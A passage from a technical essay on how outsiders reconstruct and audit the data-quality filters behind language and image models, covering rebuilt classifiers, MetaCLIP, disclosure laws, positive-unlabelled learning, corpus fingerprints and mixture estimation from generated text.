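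The social differences were smaller. With other factors held constant, a newspaper's average score was one point higher with each doubling of local home values, each quadrupling of the school's size, or each 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. Newspapers from rural schools scored lower than those from urban ones. Together, these factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools, and the effect of home values was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added race or voting to the model.

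The researchers also checked whether the filter's scores agreed with other judgments of quality. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy got similar scores. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

The large effects probably hold for OpenAI's own filter too. Any classifier trained to favor news, Wikipedia and books over ordinary web pages should score election coverage high and school announcements low, whichever book collection it was trained on. An effect of one point may not hold, because using different books or changing how the filter handles length could easily shift scores by that much.

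The effect of a score difference on removal also depends on where the scores fall. Under OpenAI's keep rule, raising a page's score from 0.89 to 0.90 adds about three percentage points to its chance of being kept, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds less than 0.02 percentage points. Estimating how many rural articles GPT-3's filter removed would therefore require the whole distribution of scores, not just the average.

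Gao used a copy of the filter to test whether OpenAI had filtered too much. OpenAI had not released its data or models, so he reused the type of classifier behind Pile-CC. He applied it at six levels of strictness, collected 40 gigabytes of text at each level, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. Text resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then declined sharply. This suggests that the classifier was favouring pages like its positive examples over good writing in general.

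OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its data, more than Gao did at any setting, but this doesn't show that GPT-3's filter was too strict. Gao's classifier learned only from Reddit-linked pages, and he did not expect the best thresholds to carry over to other classifiers. A filter that had also learned from books might not discard them so quickly. Gururangan and colleagues still cite Gao's result as evidence about "the GPT-3 quality filter", the name they also use for their own copy, though the two copies differ in positive examples, model type and text extraction.

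Later researchers also build on earlier reconstructions. *AboutMe* (2024), which uses people's descriptions of themselves on web pages to study the effects of filtering, reuses the training examples that Gururangan and colleagues chose, and builds its version of the Pile's filter from a sample of OpenWebText2. Reusing Gururangan and colleagues' examples makes results easier to compare, but if the two studies agree, part of the reason may be that they share a guess about OpenAI's books.

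### Rebuilt filters in an audit of dialect

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 filters treat African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. They could obtain 14 from the people who had made or evaluated them. They rebuilt the other two, the Pile-CC filter and the one for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

To reconstruct PaLM's filter, Deas and colleagues trained fastText on 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples, dividing the positives equally among Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books. They say the original filter's books came from RedPajama-v1, but that open dataset came out in 2023, a year after PaLM, so Google cannot have used it. The RedPajama-v1 books were no longer available, so they substituted Project Gutenberg, which consists mostly of books old enough to be out of copyright. As a result, their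 copy learned to recognize good books from much older prose than a modern collection would contain.

The Pile-CC copy shows that rebuilders can lose details even when the developer has published its settings and code, as EleutherAI had. Deas and colleagues used OpenWebText instead of OpenWebText2, took their negative examples from a differently processed version of Common Crawl, and left fastText on its default settings. Those settings use only single words, whereas the Pile's filter also used word pairs.

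The main test compared web pages that an automatic classifier had labelled African American Language with an equal number it had labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. The finding would hold even if the two copies were worthless, because at least 11 of the other 14 filters show the same pattern.

The choice of test pages is a bigger weakness. The classifier that labelled them was trained on tweets. When native speakers checked its labels on C4, they found features of African American Language in only 31% of the texts it had given a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of musicians, which a quality filter ought to reject. The main test used pages with a probability of at least 0.8, though from a different corpus. Those pages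 were also about a third shorter than the comparison pages, and at least one copy of the GPT-3 filter gives longer texts higher scores. An auditor who improved the rebuilt filters but kept the same test pages might learn very little more.

### MetaCLIP and the trouble with beating the original

OpenAI gave an even shorter account of how it chose the data for CLIP, its 2021 model that matches images with captions. It had looked for image-caption pairs using 500,000 search queries, and had included up to 20,000 pairs for each. In 2023, Xu and colleagues at Meta rebuilt the procedure from these clues and called the result MetaCLIP. There is no classifier in it. It works in four steps:

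1. Make a list of 500,000 entries from four sources that OpenAI had named: frequent words in English Wikipedia, word pairs that occur together unusually often, titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and the concepts in WordNet, a dictionary database. OpenAI had left out some of the cut-offs, so Xu and colleagues estimated values that brought the list to the right length.
2. Collect image-caption pairs from Common Crawl and keep those whose caption contains at least one entry.
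3. Count how many pairs match each entry.
4. Thin out the common entries. If n pairs match an entry and n is above 20,000, each pair has a chance of 20,000/n of being selected through that entry. Pairs that match a rarer entry all stay.

Suppose two million captions contain "dog" and 5,000 contain "quokka". A caption that matches only "dog" has a 1% chance of being kept, while one that also matches "quokka" is always kept. This evens out the distribution of subjects, so the model trains on fewer near-identical dogs and a wider range of other subjects.

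With 400 million pairs and a model of the same size, MetaCLIP reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's examples, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. This is good evidence that Xu and colleagues had worked out what made OpenAI's data useful, but not that they had selected the same data. A perfect copy of the procedure, applied to the same raw material, should have scored about the same as the original. The higher score suggests that something differed, probably at least the raw material, since Meta could not use OpenAI's collection of pairs. OpenAI has not released that collection, so no one can count how many pairs the two datasets share.

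*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) illustrates the same point with a small experiment on ways of shrinking CC3M, a public set of about three million captioned images. Training on the whole set gave 11.5% on ImageNet, compared with 12.9% for the half selected by MetaCLIP's method and 13.4% for the half selected by a different word-frequency rule. The last rule did best, but that doesn't show that it is the most faithful copy of OpenAI's procedure.

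None of this is a problem for a competitor. Researchers may also prefer the copy because Meta published more about it. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), the researchers needed to know how often each kind of object appeared in several training sets. For MetaCLIP, they could add up the published counts for its 500,000 entries, but for the other datasets they had to search all the captions.

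### Filters distilled from a language model's ratings

Missing examples caused problems for all of these rebuilds. Some newer filters, such as Gaperon's, avoid this by training on ratings that a large language model gives to sample pages according to a written prompt. Training a small classifier on a large model's output in this way is called distillation.

FineWeb-Edu's filter is the best-known example. As Deas and colleagues summarise it, Llama 3 70B rated pages for educational content, and a classifier built on a small text-embedding model learned from the ratings. FineWeb-Edu's developers published their filter, so nobody needs to rebuild it, but the method shows what a private filter of this type would depend on. Anyone who knows the prompt and can run the rating model can label as many public pages as they like. The developer of such a filter would therefore have to keep secret a prompt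 that may fit on one page, whereas OpenAI could protect WebText by withholding a collection of documents.

The new labels won't match the old ones exactly, because a language model's output is often partly random and the same page can receive different ratings. The outsider will probably also sample different pages. With hundreds of thousands of ratings, though, most of this noise should average out, and the remaining disagreement should resemble that between two training runs of the same recipe.

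An outsider who wants to match the developer's filter closely should train the small classifier, even if they can afford to have the large model rate everything. The developer's filter makes mistakes when it predicts the large model's ratings, as Gaperon's small classifier did. Training the same kind of classifier on similar ratings would probably reproduce many of those mistakes, which using the large model directly would not.

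Access to the rating model matters as much as the prompt. Anyone who has downloaded Llama 3 can run it indefinitely. If the developer used a commercial model that its owner later withdrew, neither outsiders nor the developer could produce the same ratings again. A company that rated with its own unreleased model would be better protected, though other strong models may well give similar ratings when the prompt is clear. None of the studies here tests this.

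A vague description of the prompt may not be enough to rebuild the filter. FineWeb-Edu's and Gaperon's prompts set different criteria, and the two filters treated leaked exam questions differently. A developer that says only that it "used a language model to assess quality" has not revealed its criteria. An outsider could write several plausible prompts, build a filter from each, and rely only on the results they all share, but the developer's prompt could contain a rule that none of the guesses included.

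### What the law requires developers to disclose

So far, this section has relied only on what developers chose to publish. Two recent laws require them to publish some information, but little about filters.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for it. Most of the template concerns sources, such as the names of large public datasets and the main websites that the company's own crawler visited. The part on processing covers how the company respects copyright holders who have opted out and, in general terms, what it does to remove illegal content. Companies can describe keyword lists or classifiers in general terms without giving away trade secrets. Describing other processing, including quality filtering, is optional. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6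 Astra gives little information about its filtering beyond the names of the stages.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Among other things, they must state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why. A developer could probably comply by writing that it removed low-quality and harmful pages to make the model more useful and safer. The law does not require training examples, features, thresholds or keep rates. OpenAI's half page about GPT-3 in 2020 contained more than either law now requires.

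European regulators can request more information than the public gets. A separate part of the AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation of how they curated their data, including cleaning and filtering, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation could include details that outside rebuilders had to guess, such as where the positive examples came from, though it need not include the filter itself.

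## Learning a filter from the documents it kept

A developer that releases its filtered text reveals a good deal about the filter, even if it says almost nothing about how the filter works. The text records the filter's actual decisions, including its mistakes, while a description leaves gaps that outsiders have to guess at. Since the raw crawl is also public, an outsider can train a classifier to tell kept documents from raw ones. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, found that classifiers are surprisingly good at telling one web corpus from another. A short formula turns a classifier's output into an estimate of how likely the filter was to keep a given page.

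### From two piles of text to a keep probability

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing document x at random from the raw crawl, and k(x) the probability that the target filter keeps it. For most filters k(x) is either 0 or 1, but it can lie in between for one that makes some decisions at random, as GPT-3's did. The keep rate K is the average of k(x) over the whole crawl. The probability of drawing x from the kept corpus is then

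q(x) = k(x) p(x) / K.

Suppose recipes make up 2% of the raw crawl, and the filter keeps 40% of them but only 10% of pages overall. Recipes then make up 0.4 × 2% / 0.1 = 8% of the kept corpus, which is k(x)/K = 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times their share of the raw crawl.

Nobody can work out p(x) or q(x) for a whole web page, but the outsider needs only their ratio, which a classifier can supply. The outsider mixes equal numbers of kept and raw documents and trains the classifier to tell which pile each one came from. The best possible classifier gives x the output

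d(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x)) = k(x) / (k(x) + K),

since p(x) cancels. Solving for k(x) gives

k(x) = K d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

With a keep rate of 0.1, the outputs translate like this:

| Classifier's output d | d / (1 − d) | Keep probability k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 1 |

Here, an output of 0.5 means that the filter treats the page like an average one and so rejects it nine times in ten, not that the two verdicts are equally likely. To predict the filter's verdicts, the outsider should pass a page only if the output is above 0.833, the point above which the filter is more likely to keep a page than reject it. The highest correct output is 0.909, because even a page that the filter always keeps also occurs in the raw crawl.

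This overlap also limits how accurate the classifier can be. A surrogate that reproduces every decision of a filter with a 10% keep rate would label all the kept documents correctly, but it would also label a tenth of the raw documents as kept, because the filter would have kept them. Since the two piles are mixed equally, its accuracy is the average of 100% and 90%, or 95%. In general, a perfect copy of a deterministic filter with keep rate K scores 1 − K/2. A classifier that scored 99% on this task would be using some difference between the piles that is unrelated to the filter's decisions.

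The outsider is repeating the developer's procedure, as Nait Saada and colleagues describe it, with the kept corpus as the reference set. But if the target uses a fixed threshold, k(x) is 1 for every page above it, so a page that barely passed looks the same as the highest-scoring page in the crawl. The kept corpus shows where the threshold fell but not how the filter ranked the pages above it, so a surrogate might poorly predict what would happen if the developer raised the threshold.

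### Missing does not mean rejected

Statisticians call this kind of problem learning from positive and unlabelled examples. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) started with a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, and wanted to search a much larger general database for others that belonged in it. Biologists keep no list of proteins that do not belong, and the general database contained some that did belong. The raw crawl likewise contains pages that the filter kept.

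Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positive ones. If c is the chance that a positive example carries a label, then

p(positive | x) = p(labelled | x) / c.

A classifier trained only to separate labelled from unlabelled examples therefore gives the right probabilities apart from a constant factor, c. In a simulation where the true c was 0.2, averaging the classifier's outputs over 20 labelled examples held out from training gave an estimate of 0.193.

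RefinedWeb, for example, has about 5 trillion tokens, of which only 600 billion are public, as Mansour and Heckel note. If the public part is a random 12% sample of the documents, an outsider who treated every missing page as a reject would mislabel 88% of the pages that passed the pipeline. With the correction, a type of page that has a 6% chance of appearing in the public part had a 50% chance of passing the pipeline.

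The constant does not affect how pages rank, because every score is divided by the same number. An outsider who knows that the filter kept a tenth of its pool can rank a similar pool and take the top tenth.

Finding the keep rate from the text alone is harder. A filter that keeps 40% of recipes and 10% of pages overall produces the same mixture as one that keeps 20% of recipes and 5% overall. Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the share of positives, which here is the keep rate K, cannot be recovered from two samples drawn separately, as the kept and raw piles usually are. Recovering it takes an extra assumption, such as that the filter always keeps at least some kinds of page. The classifier's highest correct output is then 1/(1 + K), so a maximum of 0.909 implies a keep rate of 0.1.

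In practice, one abnormally high output could set the ceiling. In their own version of the problem, Elkan and Noto prefer to average the outputs over all the labelled examples. Averaging also works here if the filter has a fixed threshold, because every kept page should score 1/(1 + K). But a mediocre classifier gives many kept pages too low a score. If the true keep rate were 10% but the average score were 0.8, the outsider would estimate a keep rate of 25%. The formulas also assume that the outputs are true probabilities. This is roughly true for logistic regression, but several other methods need a correction first. Where a developer has published the size of its pool before and after filtering, those figures are probably a better guide to the keep rate.

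### What page addresses add

Many open corpora include the address of every page. FineWeb also lists the crawl and archive file that each page came from. An outsider can open the same archive file and check which of its pages are in the corpus. If the corpus is complete, this labels every page in the file as kept or rejected. The outsider can then train a classifier to learn k(x) directly, without the density ratio, and find the keep rate by counting.

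Addresses also let the outsider extract the text of present and missing pages from their original HTML with the same program, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by their formatting. The outsider can also use addresses to pair a present page with a missing one from the same website and month, which removes many other irrelevant differences.

The addresses do not show why a page is missing. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which ran several public pipelines on web text, FineWeb's pipeline filters web addresses, extracts text, identifies the language, applies several sets of quality rules and removes near-duplicates. Of the raw pages that passed language identification, FineWeb's pipeline kept only 33.2%, and C4's kept 46.8%. Neither pipeline includes a learned quality classifier. If a developer added one at the end, the earlier steps would still account for most of the missing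 pages.

### OpenAI's classifier for its own filter

OpenAI has used the density ratio to undo a side effect of one of its own filters. Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the classifiers to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if that meant losing many harmless pictures, and they removed about 5% of the data.

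OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a blog post from the same year, reports that when prompted for "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions, but the word "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that women appeared in sexualised contexts more often in the collection, and that the filters might also be biased.

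To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to tell filtered from unfiltered data, treating the two as equally likely beforehand. It then gave each remaining image a weight in training equal to

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

In the notation above, this weight is (1 − d)/d, or K/k(x). It is highest for the kinds of image that the filter removed at the highest rate. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a collection with equal numbers of each. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures are cats, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. The formula gives the same two-to-one ratio. The overall keep rate is 0.375, so the weights are 0.375/0.25 = 1.5 for dogs and 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 for cats.

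The same classifier could have been used to study the filter. In OpenAI's example, an image to which the classifier assigns an "unfiltered" probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. Since the filter kept about 95% of all images, it must have kept roughly 0.95/4, or 24%, of images like that one.

OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak. It put a linear model on top of features from a small version of CLIP, because a more powerful model might "learn the exact function implemented by our filters". Every image still in the dataset had passed the filter, so an exact copy would assign k(x) = 1 to all of them and give them all the same weight, which would correct nothing. To restore the balance, OpenAI needed to know how often the filter kept broad kinds of image, and a classifier that only approximated the filter's decisions on individual images was good enough for that. After the correction,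 both words were within 1% of their original frequency.

Someone copying the filter, by contrast, wants a classifier accurate enough to predict its individual decisions. OpenAI evidently thought such a classifier was possible, at least for a developer with the complete data from before and after filtering, but it did not report training one. It later dealt with the bias more simply, by making the next model's filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this change left more training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

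### Telling web corpora apart

Mansour and Heckel measured the fingerprint a pipeline leaves on text, a statistical trace that lets a classifier identify which dataset the text came from. They fine-tuned a small language model (160 million parameters) to identify which of seven open corpora, all made from Common Crawl, a single document came from. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 new documents from each.

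Corpora with similar pipelines should be the hardest to tell apart. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all use language identification, hand-written rules and deduplication, with no learned quality filter. The classifier identified the right one of the three 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb, it reached 87.4%. Two machine learning researchers studied some labelled examples, then tried the same task on 50 documents from each corpus and averaged 63%. Two people is a tiny sample, but their results suggest that the differences are hard to see.

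To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the C4 and FineWeb documents and trained a new classifier on each version. For some versions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every document.

| Version of the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, with the format preserved | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
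| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word counts only, using a simpler classifier | 63.5% |

Rewording alone made little difference, while removing the formatting caused a drop of about 15 percentage points. C4's rules probably explain at least part of that drop. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists them, and one deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. This removes headings and most list items, leaving blocks of full sentences. A classifier that relied on this pattern would have identified a real rule of the pipeline, though a rather trivial one.

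Length and date may also have helped. C4 documents average 477 tokens and FineWeb documents 700. All of C4 comes from one crawl in April 2019, while FineWeb covers many crawls, so any mention of a later event would rule out C4.

Increasing the classifier's size from 25 million to 410 million parameters changed three-way accuracy by only 0.56 points, and quadrupling the training text added 0.82 points. But a classifier built on a model with 8 billion parameters reached 82%, compared with 73% for the standard one on the same reduced training set. The standard classifier was therefore missing some of the available signal, so keep probabilities calculated from its outputs would be somewhat inaccurate. FastText did clearly worse than the language models. A linear classifier on top of a frozen language model did no better than guessing, which suggests that a deliberately weak classifier like OpenAI's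 can easily be too weak to learn anything.

Accuracy rose to 95.2% when Mansour and Heckel joined documents from the same corpus into texts of 2,048 tokens. Joining documents would help someone identify which pipeline produced a large batch of text, but it doesn't help someone copy a filter, because a filter has to judge one page at a time.

These fingerprints also show up in text written by models trained on the corpora. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) extends the idea from web text to collections of conversations between people and language models.

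### What the classifier learns besides the filter

Mansour and Heckel compared finished corpora with each other, so their classifier could use any difference between the pipelines that produced them. An outsider who compares a finished corpus with the raw crawl has the same problem. The surrogate learns the effects of text extraction, language identification and deduplication along with those of the quality judgement, which may be the weakest signal.

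DCLM's documents were the easiest to recognize. The classifier told them from those of any other corpus with 97% to 99% accuracy. DCLM has an unusual quality filter, but Mansour and Heckel point to a more basic difference in how its text was extracted. Its extraction program, resiliparse, very often puts blank lines between sentences. If an outsider trained a surrogate to tell DCLM's documents from Common Crawl's ready-made text, the surrogate could do very well by looking for blank lines. It would then pass nearly all other pages extracted with resiliparse.

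Language can mislead in the same way. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, only 24.3% of raw pages passed the language check in DCLM's pipeline, which accepts only English. A surrogate that checked only whether a page passes as English would correctly label every DCLM document and about 76% of the raw pages, reaching 88% accuracy without measuring quality.

Deduplication biases the classifier in a subtler way. Suppose 50 websites carry the same press release and the quality filter would pass every copy. Deduplication leaves one of the raw crawl's 50 copies in the corpus, so the classifier infers a keep probability of 2% and learns to treat similar text as low quality. Deduplication also violates Elkan and Noto's assumption that the labelled examples are a random sample of the positives, because each copy of a widely copied page is much less likely to appear among them.

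Statisticians have methods for such biased samples, but most require either an estimate of the chance that each example's label would be visible or a restrictive assumption about how the labels came about. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a more general assumption. For web text, it is probably easier to deduplicate the raw crawl first, though the outsider's program may keep a different copy of a document than the developer's did.

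The general remedy is a better comparison set. If the outsider can reproduce every stage before the quality filter, then p(x) can represent the pages that reached the filter, and any remaining difference comes from the filter. The earlier stages usually apply standard rules with public code, so this is feasible up to a point. But an error in reproducing any of them creates another difference between the comparison set and the kept documents, which a strong classifier is likely to detect.

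The comparison can be clean when the developer or someone else provides the data for it, as with C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* accompanies three versions of the corpus: the finished one, the same corpus without the block-list step, and the English pages before any of the other filters. The first two differ by a single rule, which removes any document containing a word from a list of obscenities. That list is public, but someone who had never seen it could reconstruct much of it by finding the words that occur in the version without the block list and never in the finished one. This method would also pick up some innocent words that appear only in documents with listed ones.

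FineWeb-Edu allows a similar comparison for a learned filter. Its developers made it by running their educational classifier on FineWeb, so both corpora went through the same extraction, rules and deduplication. Mansour and Heckel's classifier told the two apart 78.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% for C4 and FineWeb. The quality filter was therefore harder to detect than the difference between two sets of hand-written rules, even though it discarded more than nine documents out of ten.

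### How close the copies come

No published study appears to have trained a surrogate on kept and raw documents and then measured how closely it matched the true filter. Mansour and Heckel's result for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu comes closest. They were not trying to copy the filter, but their figure allows a rough estimate of how well they would have done.

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu 1.3 trillion, or about 9%. FineWeb-Edu's documents are longer on average, so its share of documents is nearer 6%. A perfect copy of the filter would therefore have scored about 97%, well above the 78% that the classifier reached. Suppose its errors fell equally on both corpora. Out of 1,000 FineWeb documents, the results would look like this:

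| | Real filter keeps | Real filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier says FineWeb-Edu | 47 | 173 | 220 |
| Classifier says FineWeb | 13 | 767 | 780 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The classifier and the real filter agree on 81% of documents, with a kappa of about 0.27. Rejecting every document would match the filter more often. The real filter keeps only about a fifth of the documents the classifier selects.

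This is too pessimistic about the method, because the classifier's threshold was wrong for copying a filter. It chose the more likely corpus, so it labelled a page "FineWeb-Edu" whenever d was above 0.5. With a keep rate of 6%, that includes any page with a better than 6% chance of being kept. An outsider would instead set the threshold at about 0.89, where the chance of being kept reaches one half. The surrogate would then pick far fewer pages and be right about a higher proportion of them, but the published accuracy does not show how much higher. A larger classifier and more training text would presumably also help.

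*FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, by a programmer known as kenhktsui, describes an attempt to replace FineWeb-Edu's classifier with a faster copy. This copy was trained on better evidence, the same 0-to-5 Llama 3 ratings that the original learned from. On more than a million web documents, the Spearman correlation between the two classifiers' scores was between 0.58 and 0.59. If the scores were jointly normal, two filters with that correlation would have only about two-fifths of their documents in common when each kept its top 10%.

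The copy did worst on highly rated pages, which matter most. It gave a 4 to only 24 of the 819 test pages that Llama 3 had rated 4. If a rating of 3 or more means keep, it found 40% of the pages that Llama 3 would keep, and 72% of its picks were correct. kenhktsui attributes this to fastText having less capacity than the original's neural network. A surrogate that uses the wrong kind of model can evidently miss many pages even when it has the right examples. Using a neural network to copy a filter based on word counts should be easier, since the network can learn to imitate the filter's scores.

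A competitor may need much less than this. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, comment sections and academic writing. It measured how common each of the 576 combinations was in the text that a quality filter selected, then drew documents at random from the corpus to match those proportions. This is in effect a surrogate filter whose probability of keeping a page depends only on the page's topic and format.

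They trained models of 1 billion parameters on the results and averaged their scores over nine tests.

| Training text | FineWeb-Edu's classifier | DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random documents in the filter's proportions | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| The filter's own selection | 54.2 | 55.1 |

For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the proportions alone recovered 84% of the benefit. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which introduced that classifier, had already sampled 50,000 documents from each corpus and found that the classifier strongly favours topics such as education and history over business, entertainment and travel. For DCLM's classifier, the proportions recovered only 35%, so most of its benefit seems to come from choosing the right documents within each category. These percentages are rough, because the gaps are only a few points and the models are small. Still,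 a rival with a sample of the kept text might be able to reproduce most of the benefit of some filters with a table of 576 numbers. An auditor would learn little from that table about which individual pages the filter rejects.

Nobody seems to have published a full reconstruction of a private filter from the text it kept. One reason is that most groups that release a corpus also release its filter, or describe it well enough that reconstructing it from the text would be a waste of effort.

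A researcher could test this properly on DCLM's filter, because its classifier, code and data are all public. They would train a surrogate on the pages that reached the classifier and the pages it kept, without using the classifier itself, and then count how often the two agree. Even if they agreed closely, the method would be hard to use on the filters of large AI companies, which generally keep their training corpora private too, so that outsiders can usually examine only the trained model.

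## What a trained model reveals about its data filter

Outsiders without the filter or the corpus can still collect text that the trained model generates. They can often download its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, and sometimes its weights. The filter influenced the model only through the text it let in, so an outsider has to infer the training text from the model and then the filter from that text. Most published research attempts only the first step, with good results for whole corpora, worse results for the shares of different sources within a corpus, and poor results for single documents.

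### Recognising a corpus in generated text

A base model, trained to predict text but not yet turned into an assistant, produces text similar to its training data when given a random first word. Mansour and Heckel used this to test whether the fingerprints they had found in web corpora survive training. They took three base models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM's corpus, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 texts with each model, starting each text from one token drawn from those that begin documents in the model's training corpus. Their classifier, which they had already trained on real documents from the three corpora, identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% of the real documents.

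The fingerprint therefore survives training almost intact. But the classifier only had to choose among three corpora it had been trained on, and an outsider studying a private filter has no sample of that filter's output to train on. Given text from a model trained on a private corpus, the classifier would pick whichever of the three corpora was most similar. That might still be a useful hint. If the text resembled DCLM's more than FineWeb-Edu's, the developer might have chosen positive examples similar to DCLM's. But DCLM's blank lines make its documents easy to recognise, so the resemblance might only mean that the developer used the same text extractor. Mansour and Heckel tested the effect of removing formatting from original documents, but not from generated ones.

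An outsider could also use the generated text as a substitute for the kept documents and train a classifier to separate it from the raw crawl. But the classifier would learn to detect machine-written text. Training a second model on the raw crawl and comparing the two models' outputs would avoid this problem, because both sets of text would be machine-written. That would require a whole additional training run, and none of the studies discussed here tries it.

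### Estimating the mixture

Developers train most models on several sources and choose how much of each to include. Mansour and Heckel tested whether generated text reflects these proportions, using SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources. Its creators released two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on all seven sources and one on only four, and published the proportions. Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each model and classified them by source. The resulting proportions were close to the true ones for most sources. When they used the seven-source classifier on text from the four-source model, it assigned almost nothing to scientific papers or the Stack Exchange question sites, which were not in that model's training data. C4 was also absent, but the classifier assigned some text to it because it confused C4 with other pages from Common Crawl.

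Plain counting gives biased results whenever the classifier makes systematic mistakes like this one. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, measure the mistakes on documents of known origin and then correct for them. Suppose there are only two sources, web pages and computer code, and the classifier gives these average probabilities on known documents (the figures are invented):

| True source | Average probability of "web" | Average probability of "code" |
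|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Code | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This table is a confusion matrix. If the model's generated text gets an average "web" probability of 0.41, a naive estimate would be 41% web. But if w is the real web share, the average should be

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.41,

so w = 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3. The model's output is 30% web, and the classifier's habit of mistaking code for web pages accounts for the rest. With more sources, there is one such equation for each, and Luo and colleagues look for the shares that come closest to satisfying all of them, with no share below zero and a total of one.

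The correction becomes unstable when the sources are similar, because it divides by the gap between the two "web" probabilities. Here the gap is 0.7. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the gap would be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the observed average would become an error of ten points in the estimated share.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on models with published training mixtures. They measured the overlap between the true and estimated mixtures by taking the smaller of the two shares for each source and adding these up. The overlap is 100% when the mixtures are identical.

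| Categories | Model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 95% |
| 6 broad sources | OLMo, 1 billion | 94% |
| 6 broad sources | Amber, 13 billion | 79% |
| 17 parts of the Pile | Pythia, 12 billion | 66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 30% |

The scores near 95% are less impressive than they look, because OLMo's real mixture was 81.1% web text and guessing "all web" without looking at the model would score 81%. The method also does badly on small sources. It estimated Stack Exchange at 0.08% of OLMo's data, when the true figure was 2.9%. For a later model, OLMo-3, it estimated Wikipedia at 8.3% instead of 0.04%, and books at 3.4% instead of 12.6%. The correction adds only a few points. Without it, the overlap would have been 93% for the smaller LLaMA model and 26% for StarCoder.

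Luo and colleagues also treated C4 and the rest of Common Crawl as separate sources, which cut the overlap for that LLaMA model from 95% to 42%. This test bears most directly on filters, since C4 is itself a filtered selection from Common Crawl. Their claim that no classifier could tell the two apart, because both contain the same kind of text, seems too strong. In RedPajama, the collection from which SlimPajama was made, Mansour and Heckel's classifier identified the source of real documents 98.25% of the time, with C4 and Common Crawl among the six options. Guessing between those two would have limited it to about 83%. Luo and colleagues trained their classifier on 5,000 documents per source, so a better one might well separate the two, although Mansour and Heckel's classifier still mixed them up in generated text.

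In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained small models on a fixed mixture in which they had replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the text with a dataset of toxic writing, the kind of material a toxicity filter should remove. The method estimated the toxic shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. These estimates ranked the models correctly, which could help someone choose which model to inspect first, but each was two to three percentage points too high. A safety filter that removes one document in a thousand changes the mixture by about 0.1 percentage points, a twentieth of that error or less.

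The results also depend on how the outsider prompts the model. Luo and colleagues used neutral prompts because asking for explanatory writing cut the overlap for OLMo from 94% to 23%, although it improved the result for Amber. The method assumes that each kind of text looks the same in the model's output as in its training data, and that the outsider has listed every source in advance. If a private corpus contained an unlisted source, the method would divide that source's share among the others.

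### What a tokenizer's merges record

Companies that keep their models closed often publish the tokenizer so that customers can work out what a query will cost before sending it. Nearly all of them build it with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with text cut into single bytes (roughly, single characters). It counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer includes the list of these merges in order.

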